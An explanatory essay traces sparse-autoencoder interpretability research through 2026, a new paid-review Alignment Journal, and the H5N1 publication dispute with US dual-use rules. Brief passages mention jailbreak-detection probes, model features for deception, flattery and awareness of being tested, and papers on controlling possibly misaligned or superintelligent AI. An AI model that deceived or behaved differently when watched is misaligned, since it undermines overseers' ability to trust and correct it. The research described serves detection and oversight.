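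Cunningham's team, which Sharkey supervised, posted its preprint on 15 September 2023. To score a feature, the team showed a language model text that activated the feature and asked it for a description. The model then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other text, and the score was the correlation between the predictions and the actual responses. A feature for the letter W scored 0.55, while one that the model described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning the description failed to predict its responses. On average the features scored higher than those from other automatic methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

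Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their paper 19 days later. They studied a model with one layer and 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Three of these features responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. One of the three seemed to follow no clear rule until the researchers noticed that it responded more strongly to base64 that decodes into readable characters, a distinction they had not thought to look for.

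Bricken and colleagues also invited comment from Neel Nanda, who was not at Anthropic, and published his replication with the paper. He confirmed the main results on another small model. But more than half of his autoencoder's features hardly ever fired, and almost all of these were copies of a single feature he could not interpret.

A member of Cunningham's team compared the two papers on the forum three days after Anthropic's appeared. According to *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, both teams were pleasantly surprised by the overlap, which served as a form of replication. The replication was fairly weak because both teams had read the interim report, used the same kind of autoencoder and relied on similar methods of judging features. If those methods were unreliable, both papers would be wrong, just as two chemists who follow the same notebook can share a mistake.

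### Who got the credit

Both papers credited the interim report. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they were building on it. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's group "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning", whereas Anthropic had been exploring it as one of several approaches. They also cited the forum posts that led up to Cunningham's preprint. Cunningham later joined Anthropic and co-wrote its next major paper on the method.

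Sharkey was reasonably happy with the outcome. In a later review of the post, he estimated that it had advanced this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months, and he thought the two papers partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, scrappy results. He was guessing about his own work, and the range is wide, but the two papers do show that others used the post.

Another reviewer had described the work as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. After a reply pointed out the dates, the reviewer apologised and was "more impressed". Hill and Stein found that readers of protein papers favour better-known laboratories even when they can see who came first. Here the public dates helped correct the mistake only because somebody who knew the history was reading the reviews.

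The wider literature has been less consistent in citing the interim report. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites it beside the two papers, while other papers cite only the two papers when they introduce the method. So by posting early, Sharkey's team lost little credit among the people who followed the work, and perhaps some among those who arrived later. If alignment resembles structural biology, where teams lose no citations when they finish within a month of a rival, the 19-day gap posed little risk to Cunningham's team.

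Sharkey had other regrets. The post gave "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model whose layers were 256 numbers wide held more than 100,000 features, and he felt many people took the figure too seriously despite the warnings. He had also scaled the sparsity penalty in a way that made the method harder to tune. He recalled that a member of Cunningham's team found the mistake.

The penalty had another flaw, which he thought made autoencoders underestimate the strength of each feature. A reader worked out a small example in which the true strength is 2 and the loss is the squared error plus the guess. A guess of 2 gives a loss of 2, but a guess of 1.5 gives 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. These corrections appear below the report on the same page.

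### Larger models and the missing comparison, 2024

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models and long since superseded. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features, as described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others concerned deception and flattery, and the researchers could change the model's behaviour by turning features up or down. They warned that the dictionary was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether it captured what the model was computing. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens (words or parts of words).

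Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, responded on the forum the same day. Earlier that month he had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. In *EIS XIII* (2024) he judged that the paper had achieved the first three and none of the other seven. He wrote that it showed impressive examples but did not compare autoencoders with other methods on a practical task. He also suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the research's value for safety. Several readers thought this was unfair, since the company had been open about the limits, but some of them agreed that the comparison was missing.

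In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a member of Cunningham's team estimated by eye that the Golden Gate Bridge feature related to the bridge in fewer than 10% of the cases where it fired; the name fitted only the strongest responses. He also doubted that the method could find a feature researchers had chosen in advance, such as one for a particular danger. In March a forum post had reported that autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features describing the board in a network trained on the game Othello, and another team replied that it had seen much the same.

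Outsiders could repeat the work on small models, but only Anthropic could repeat it on Claude. The company did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, citing safety and competition. There were also few possible critics. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in this kind of interpretability research worldwide, 17 of them on its own team.

### Google DeepMind's negative results, 2025

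Three results that appeared within about three months of each other changed many researchers' minds. In January *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that the usual quality scores for autoencoders were broadly similar on trained language models and on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts the model learned.

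*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025) compared classifiers built from an autoencoder's features with simpler ones and found that the autoencoder-based classifiers had no consistent advantage. An earlier forum post by the team had been more favourable. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team explains that promising results had repeatedly misled them and that each improvement disappeared once they looked hard for a strong simple alternative.

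Google DeepMind's post, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, followed in March. They tried to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request contains a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Some examples were harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The team used Google's open model Gemma 2, training its classifiers on 4,046 examples and testing them on 3,850 others with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

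The simple alternative was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The team expected a classifier based on a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar tricks better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

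Contrary to expectations, the linear probe handled unfamiliar kinds of request better than classifiers built on the autoencoder's features. Performance was measured with a standard score, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier using only one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

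The autoencoder was also losing information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activity scored 0.002 lower on familiar requests than one trained on the real activity, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations reduced the gap on unfamiliar requests to 0.039.

The autoencoders' features did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training examples included questions. A classifier could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. The team fixed the examples before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found that simpler methods could detect such problems too.

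Besides this one task, Smith and colleagues cited other groups' disappointing attempts to use autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. They concluded that autoencoders were still useful for exploring a model but were unlikely to transform interpretability, and that the field had probably invested too much in them. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both DeepMind's post and the February paper, so the two negative results are less independent than they look.

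### What the replies disputed

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that cope better with unfamiliar requests. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect that they would. He thought that if an ordinary classifier does the job better, researchers should become more doubtful about interpretability as a whole, not just autoencoders.

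Nanda answered that this was only one of many results that had changed his mind. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but such a large gap suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not a single concept in the model.

Another reader thought the comparison was unfair to autoencoders. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of the exact concept researchers want, while an autoencoder has to find the model's concepts without labels. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the researchers'. An autoencoder could represent the model's concept correctly and still do worse on the researchers' test, so the reader suggested testing whether its features predict when the model will refuse a request.

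These objections limit what the experiment can show about a model's inner concepts but do not affect the practical result. A company that wants to flag harmful requests and has labelled examples should still start with the linear probe. Marks himself accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate catalogue of a model's concepts had good reason to change their minds.

### Why the test took so long

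Researchers stated their doubts publicly from the start. In its December 2022 interim report, Conjecture's team wrote that it could not tell whether its language model features were genuine. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had found no satisfactory measure of success. Casper asked for practical comparisons in May 2024, and Kantamneni and colleagues published such comparisons in February 2025, 26 months after the interim report.

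Compute requirements do not fully explain the delay. Linear probes take little compute, and Google had already released autoencoders for Gemma that outsiders could use. Motivation probably mattered more. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that there had been surprisingly few negative results, and that earlier successes each came from one detailed example, with comparisons of varying rigour. The researchers who knew the method best were mostly trying to improve it, and Kantamneni's team admitted that they had wanted autoencoders to win.

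The Cunningham team's paper is the only early one known to have gone through formal review, and the ICLR conference accepted it for 2024 without the missing comparison (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). The preprint had compared autoencoders with other automatic ways of splitting up a model's activity, but not with a classifier trained on labelled examples for a practical task.

Anthropic published its 2023 and 2024 papers on its own website. Casper argued that peer review normally restrains exaggerated claims and that Anthropic did not take part in it. A referee in May 2024 might have asked for the same test as Casper and, unlike him, could have recommended rejecting the paper until Anthropic ran it. That might have saved up to nine months. But the referees would have had to think of the test, and Huben and colleagues' reviewers seem either not to have thought of it or not to have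 insisted on it.

The forum also suited part of DeepMind's evidence better than a journal would have. Smith and colleagues described their post as a set of findings they did not consider suitable for a paper. A LessWrong moderator curated it, partly because it reported negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues also went through the slower process of formal publication, and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, published their paper in 2025.

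### Where the method stands in 2026

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) returned to the kind of test that began this line of research, using artificial activity created from known features. The ICML 2026 version reports that three of four modern designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity. Sharkey's team had recovered nearly all of theirs, so success on one artificial test does not carry over to another. The result also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity fairly well from mostly the wrong features.

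Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders, mainly to investigate behaviour that has already caused concern. In its June 2026 notes, it calls them "a valuable tool" for this. Researchers start with a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the features that were active, such as one for the model's awareness of being tested. They can then search other conversations for the same feature. In 2025, Nanda and Marks still saw a similar role for autoencoders, as a source of ideas to check by other means.

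The notes describe two practical problems. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried averaging the model's activity over a whole turn before passing it to the autoencoder. In one example, a model answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version picked out wrong answers to number puzzles.

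Both autoencoders had been trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers used as a judge, rated the averaged features the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with the averaged features, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones, which often matched specific words. Both sets of features came from autoencoders, so we can't tell from these figures whether either would help an investigator more than a plain summary of the conversation.

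## The Alignment Journal: adding formal review

Journal editors and reviewers can require the kind of practical test that Stephen Casper could only ask for. Early in 2026, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced that they were founding a philanthropically funded journal for AI alignment. They argued that researchers review too little of each other's work because they gain almost nothing from it, and proposed paying reviewers.

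### What the founders thought was missing

The founders criticised every existing venue for alignment research. Traditional journals were slow, expensive and conservative, and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences were faster but favoured short-term gains in capability, and their reviewers were rushed and had little incentive to be thorough. Workshops filtered papers poorly and gave authors no formal publication for their CVs. Preprints and forum posts reached readers immediately, but experts examined only the most popular ones in depth.

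Researchers outside alignment have similar complaints about conferences. In October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which had reviewed all its papers in one annual conference round, began to accept submissions throughout the year. Its editors explained that a conference must assign all its reviewers at once, so it chooses people who are available but may not know the subject. MacKinlay and Riedel had chosen a journal over a conference partly for this reason. They wanted to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, and they thought deadlines made reviewers careless.

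They had hoped to take their first submissions in April at the earliest, but began later, by inviting selected authors. They said they would open submissions to everyone in October, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit a paper.

That day the Alignment Journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none as published. One proves when a panel of AI reviewers, each possibly misaligned, can safely approve another AI system's actions. Another surveys the weaknesses of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Two of the papers had no reviewers yet, one had one of the two it needed, and the survey had two of the three it needed. These figures are from opening day, so they are weak evidence of how fast the journal will be. The founders want to get from submission to publication in about a month,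 though they did not expect to manage this at first.

### How a paper goes through review

A researcher who proves a theorem about when one AI system can safely supervise another must post the paper under her own name on arXiv or one of four other preprint archives before submitting it to the Alignment Journal. The preprint dates her claim, so she won't lose priority if a reviewer is slow.

The journal requires a preprint before review, but the editors make an exception for kinds of paper that the appropriate archive does not accept. Without this exception, some computer scientists could not get their review articles and position papers reviewed, because arXiv will not post them until they have been reviewed elsewhere.

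An editor can decline a paper at once. If it passes this check, it goes on the public list, and any researcher can volunteer to review it. The founders think that people who ask to read a paper will read it more carefully than people who agree as a favour. A volunteer may be the author's friend or rival, so the editor still has to assess each one. Public listing also has a drawback for authors, since anyone who sees a paper leave the list unpublished can guess that the editors rejected it or the author withdrew it. The founders reply that several machine learning conferences already make rejections public.

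*An alignment journal features and policies* tentatively proposes that, in the next stage, the reviewers know who the author is but are anonymous to her, and that their discussion is confidential. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the names of all reviewers except those granted permanent anonymity. If they reject it, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the author may publish the discussion if she thinks they treated her unfairly.

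Some of these arrangements were firmer than others when the journal opened:

| Part of the process | Status on 22 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Named preprint | Required |
| Public list of papers, with volunteer reviewers | In use |
| Summary by a reviewer | Promised for every published paper |
| Payment, with a bonus for early reviews | Promised, but no rates on the homepage |
| Confidential discussion, names published on acceptance | Tentative proposal, though the founders still advertised "attributed" review |

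The founders also promised an ethics review for demonstrable, immediate harms. The review could keep a dangerous paper out of the journal, but it couldn't keep the finding secret, because the author must already have posted the preprint.

### An abstract by someone other than the author

The Alignment Journal will publish each accepted paper with two abstracts, one by the author and one by a reviewer. In the second, which the homepage now calls a "review summary", the reviewer explains what the paper adds, what its limits are and who would benefit from reading it. At most journals, readers learn only that a paper passed review, even if the reviewers wrote pages about its weak points.

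The founders tried this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. One paper, by Aryeh Brill, presents a mathematical model of how general abilities arise in AI systems. According to Brill's abstract, these abilities emerge abruptly once a system reaches a certain size. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, thought this was the paper's most important observation. But he warned that nothing in the model learns, that the paper does not address why the jump happens, and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic. Someone who read only Brill's abstract would probably have missed these limits.

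Under ODYSSEY's instructions, reviewers were to describe a weakness rather than call the paper weak, so that readers could judge for themselves. Under the journal's plans, an author does not have to endorse the reviewer's abstract, but she can withdraw the paper if she objects to something in the abstract and cannot persuade the reviewer or the editors to change it. The possibility of withdrawal gives reviewers a reason to be fair, and perhaps also to soften criticism the author dislikes. Only accepted papers get a reviewer's abstract, so a rejected preprint stays on arXiv without any warning from the reviewers who found its faults.

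### What a reviewer earns

The founders expected to pay between $500 and $2,000 for most reviews. Their draft formula has four parts:

- **Base pay:** $100, plus $20 for each page of the paper, leaving out appendices.
- **Quality:** the base pay doubles if the review is excellent.
- **Speed:** $100 for each week before a four-week deadline.
- **Abstract:** $300 for the reviewer who writes it.

The base payment for a 20-page paper is $100 + (20 × $20) = $500. A reviewer who sends a standard review one week early earns $500 + $100 = $600. If she sends an excellent review two weeks early and writes the abstract, she earns (2 × $500) + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

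For this paper, an excellent rating adds $500 to the reviewer's pay, while finishing a week sooner adds $100. A reviewer who cares only about money should hurry only if it lowers her chance of an excellent rating by less than 20 percentage points. For a five-page paper, the base is $200, so an excellent rating adds only $200, and hurrying pays unless it lowers her chance by more than 50 points. The formula rewards hurrying most on short papers, although a short proof can be very hard to check.

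The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical research paper in the United States costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce. They call the formula a starting point and say they will change it, or drop payment altogether, if it has bad effects.

### The ODYSSEY trial

At ODYSSEY, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the abstract. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so the cost per paper was about $850, including the abstract.

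The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. The first reports came in promptly. After the conference, reviewers were slower to answer authors' replies, perhaps because the organisers were paying for reports and not for the discussion afterwards, or because the conference deadline had motivated everyone and had now passed. The journal has no such deadline, so it will soon be clearer which explanation is right.

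The trial is good evidence that reviewers will write these abstracts and that authors will tolerate them. It is much weaker evidence about payment, because when the founders reported on the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the scheme, and there was no unpaid group for comparison. The journal could learn more by offering the speed bonus on a random half of its papers, though with few submissions a clear answer would take a long time.

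The founders have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. These figures don't measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. To find that out, someone would have to record the errors that readers discover after publication, or ask other experts to check a sample of accepted papers.

### What the journal turns away

A paper in the Alignment Journal should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. It might be a theorem, a formal framework or, in the editors' words, a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The journal also welcomes experiments that test such a claim and rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems.

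The editors decline several common kinds of alignment paper without review. These include benchmarks, datasets, and evaluations of what models can do or tend to do, unless the evaluation includes a theoretical or conceptual advance. They also decline interpretability papers that report what researchers found inside a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

The editors say they would like more negative results, such as impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. A researcher who spends three months on a method that does not work, and cannot say why, would probably have to post her result elsewhere.

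These rules would have excluded much of the work on sparse autoencoders. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a finding about one model. Google DeepMind's negative results might have counted as a refutation, but they rested mainly on one task and one family of models. The paper that found similar quality scores for trained and random models might have had a better chance of acceptance, because it concerns what can be concluded from such scores in general.

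Early in 2026 the founders said they did not yet plan to publish replications of experiments, and one of them thought replications mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. The journal's later rules invite refutations. If both positions still apply, a team that repeats a published experiment could submit its paper only if the original result fails to replicate. *PLOS Biology*, by contrast, began accepting second papers that confirm a recent finding.

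Even within its scope, the journal can review only a small part of what alignment researchers write. One large collection of alignment texts from the early 2020s included 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 texts from blogs and personal websites, and only 707 arXiv papers. The balance has probably changed since then, and many of the posts were never meant to be papers. But at its 2021 rate, the forum would receive about 700 posts a year. If the journal reviewed one paper a week, it would review about 50 a year and pay reviewers roughly $150,000.

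Some of the work the journal declines will still get formal review, because machine learning conferences readily accept benchmarks and evaluations. The founders chose to focus on theory because conferences serve it badly. Short notes, unexplained failures and reports on companies' own websites suit neither conferences nor the journal, so their readers will still depend on comments and private feedback.

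### Disputes, conflicts and unfair rejections

The founders have published a list of the risks of paid review. One is that payment can weaken people's other motives. They cite Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. Similarly, a researcher who used to review out of duty might start to consider whether $600 is worth her weekend.

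Since an editor decides which reviews are excellent, reviewers may resent a low rating or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. Editors might also reward their friends. This is a serious risk in a small field, where many people qualified to review a paper know its author. Several of the journal's editors and advisers work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose researchers are likely to submit papers.

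The journal has some protection against this. The full board of eight senior editors hears appeals, and a member of the separate advisory board can act as an ombudsman for complaints about editors. One of the founders said that funding from AI companies would carry more risk of bias than it was worth. But the journal had not yet decided its policy on conflicts of interest when the founders published their plans for payment.

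Some well-qualified reviewers cannot take the money, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and foreign students on certain visas. The founders plan to let them give it to a charity, which they admit is a weaker incentive.

They also accept that an anonymous reviewer could still get a good paper rejected unfairly. Their proposal may make this slightly more tempting, because a reviewer who recommends a bad paper will normally see her name published beside it, while one who gets a good paper rejected stays anonymous. The author can publish the discussion, which would expose poor arguments but not the person who made them. The editor knows who wrote each review, so preventing unfair rejections depends largely on whether editors keep track of harsh or careless reviewers and stop inviting them.

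### Where AI can help a reviewer

The founders intend to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, because a ban would be hard to enforce, but people will remain responsible for what they submit. They are also developing software that checks papers before review and flags mistakes an editor can quickly confirm. If the software proves accurate, the journal may automatically return flagged papers to their authors and invite them to fix the problem or explain why there isn't one.

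Reviewers may also receive a report from a commercial AI service, which would cost about $30 to $50 per paper. The AI would have no vote, and reviewers would see its report only after submitting their own, so that it did not steer them all towards the same points.

A much larger experiment supports this division of labour. AAAI, a major AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, with one of the largest gaps in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important. Only 13.8% of reviewers said that the AI review had changed their evaluation. These results are opinions, so they can't establish how many of the errors were real.

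Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the weaker skill directly in *TASTE*. They gave AI models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. The human figure is well short of 100%, which fits the forum users' complaint that alignment researchers disagree about which work matters.

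In November Sarah Wang (2026) reported a rerun in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, although models had become much better at mathematics and programming in the meantime. The differences between models may mean little, because guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%. The August model's 60% is at the edge of that range, so even its small advantage could be luck.

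The Alignment Journal judges whether papers are correct, give insight, and are worth some researchers' time to read now. AI can already help check correctness, and in mathematics a proof checker can sometimes settle it. On the other two criteria, an editor who relied on one of the tested models might do little better than chance.

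## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012: publishing hazardous biology

Hazard review in biology, like the Alignment Journal's ethics review, can come after a finding is public. In 2011 the US government tried to hold back parts of two bird flu papers after one of the lead scientists had announced his result at a conference.

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it is often deadly. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) cites World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 860 laboratory-confirmed cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. Health officials feared that the virus would evolve to pass easily from person to person. Two teams found that it could at least begin to spread among mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of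 Wisconsin–Madison each produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often study in place of people.

### From a conference talk to full publication

Fouchier presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press covered the story. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*.

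That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts. It voted unanimously against publishing either in full, and wanted the journals to print the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. On 20 December the government passed this non-binding advice to the authors and editors. In its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, said the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The journals held the papers back.

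In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended the work but accepted that the public debate needed time. The pause eventually lasted a year. It stopped new experiments but did not settle what to do about the two finished papers.

The WHO brought scientists and health officials together in Geneva in February. Afterwards 22 of them, from 11 countries, called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. This time it voted unanimously to release Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to release Fouchier's after further corrections. The government agreed in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

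### Why the board changed its mind

The board's official explanation, in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), is that it had new information. The authors had clarified their results, and members had seen unpublished data on the virus in the wild and heard a classified security briefing. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future.

Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a further reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. The board had found that it "couldn't make redaction work". No good international system existed for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one.

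American policy did not provide for such a system. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that since 1985 the government had either left basic research open or classified it. Classification was impractical for work that two university laboratories had done in the open. The Dutch government tried export controls instead, which critics consider poorly suited to biology.

Michael Osterholm, another board member, complained that NIH had slanted the agenda of the second meeting and was "kicking the can down the road" on the larger policy questions. NIH denied this and answered that it had sent members a draft agenda and received no comments from him, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. (Osterholm directs CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.)

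The board's reversal is weak evidence that the details were safe. Some members may have voted for release because the only alternative left was to withhold the details from everyone, including the health officials who could use them. A third of the board still voted against releasing Fouchier's paper.

### The case for release and the case for redaction

Supporters of release argued that officials who knew which genetic changes to look for could spot a dangerous strain sooner. The six dissenters replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, in which case the laboratory results could distract from the changes that mattered. They also doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Because surveillance can improve, these objections weaken the case for releasing the details quickly more than the case for ever releasing them.

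The majority also thought the findings could help governments choose strains for vaccines and decide how much vaccine to stockpile. The dissenters expected little of this benefit soon. Governments may not have needed the details for much of it, because the general conclusion, which nobody proposed to hide, already gave them a reason to prepare.

A stronger argument for openness is that other scientists cannot check withheld results. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a later case. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Secrecy had delayed this correction and limited the number of groups who could work on a treatment. A few trusted laboratories can do the checking, as they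 eventually did with the toxin, but somebody has to choose those laboratories and supply them promptly, and that step failed with H5N1.

There was also a diplomatic argument. Countries where bird flu circulates share virus samples internationally, under a framework the WHO had only recently negotiated. In a statement reprinted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012), the WHO worried that the new research could undermine that framework. The NSABB's majority feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information. Controlled access could have met this objection only if those countries had trusted whoever controlled it.

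The main fear on the other side was misuse. The board first concluded that the details would enable others to make a transmissible virus. In March the majority thought the revised papers would not enable this soon, while the dissenters thought Fouchier's still would. Both groups had read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefing, so more information had not settled the question.

*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes a secondary worry that other laboratories might try to repeat the experiments and accidentally let a virus escape. The board answered that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions, which is reassuring about those teams but not about others who might follow their methods. In 2014 leading US government laboratories reported several lapses, including the accidental contamination of a milder flu virus with H5N1. These lapses showed that even good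 laboratories make mistakes, although none involved viruses that scientists had made more dangerous.

A journal can release withheld details later but cannot take back published ones, which favours waiting when the risk is uncertain. However, waiting can also do permanent harm if a natural pandemic begins before the people who could use the details have them. Lewis and colleagues express this dilemma by counting nature among the "bad actors", because secrecy helps a natural virus just as openness helps a person who wants to cause a pandemic.

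### Review at the wrong end of the project

By the time the government asked for redaction, Fouchier had given his talk, two journals had the manuscripts, and newspapers had reported that the experiment was possible. In Bostrom's terms, redaction could still limit the data hazard, but the idea was already public. The argument over publication then added an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute about whether to release something draws attention to it and reveals to people with bad intentions which approaches experts fear most.

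The board drew the same lesson about timing. It wrote that scientists and funders should identify such problems early in a project, and certainly before a manuscript is ready. A funder that sees the danger in a proposal can ask for a safer experiment, agree in advance who will see the results, or decline to fund the work. An editor with a finished paper has fewer choices, and by then the researchers have spent years on the work.

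### American rules from 2012 to 2026

The government launched a policy on dual-use research of concern the day before the board announced its reversal. The term means research that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Agencies had to give extra scrutiny to proposals that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and were likely to produce any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that this policy would have caught the H5N1 studies at the proposal stage.

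In 2013 the US health department set seven conditions for funding similar work on H5N1. One was that the virus to be created could also arise naturally, and another was that the researchers expected to share their results widely. Officials therefore had to consider publication before funding an experiment.

After the laboratory lapses of 2014, the government paused funding for some research that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. The health department adopted a replacement framework in December 2017, and a broader policy followed in 2024. Epstein criticised the 2024 policy for dropping the condition that the virus could arise naturally.

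On 20 July 2026 the White House replaced all of these dual-use policies with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The harm can include an information hazard. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal meets this definition. Borderline projects go to a new independent review body, which should normally advise within 90 days. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

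The policy requires much less of journals. Editors "could consider" giving risky manuscripts a stricter review, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, says the policy is not meant to impede publication. The policy also has gaps. Privately funded research is not yet covered unless the institution also takes federal money, and even then the institution mainly has to monitor and report it. Purely computational work is generally allowed.

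CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that agencies were due to put the policy into practice in mid-November. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance, but another gives them 180, which would run to January 2027. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are so broad that they will hold back work on infectious diseases. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

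### Preprint servers and selected readers

*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that only a minority of life science journals have written policies on dual-use risks. In the best-known disputes, including those over the 1918 flu virus and horsepox, editors and advisers ended up favouring publication.

bioRxiv and medRxiv screen papers for biosecurity risks as late as a journal would review them, when the work is finished and the author may already have given talks about it. If one server rejects a paper, the author can still upload it somewhere else.

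Since 2012, scientists have made some progress on sharing details with selected readers. In October 2025, *Science* published a paper on AI protein design by a team led by Microsoft researchers, who kept some of the data and code off the open web. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access to this material and sorts it into tiers by how much harm it could do. Applicants must give their identity, institution and intended use. Biosecurity experts review each request, and those approved sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to lift restrictions later, or another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

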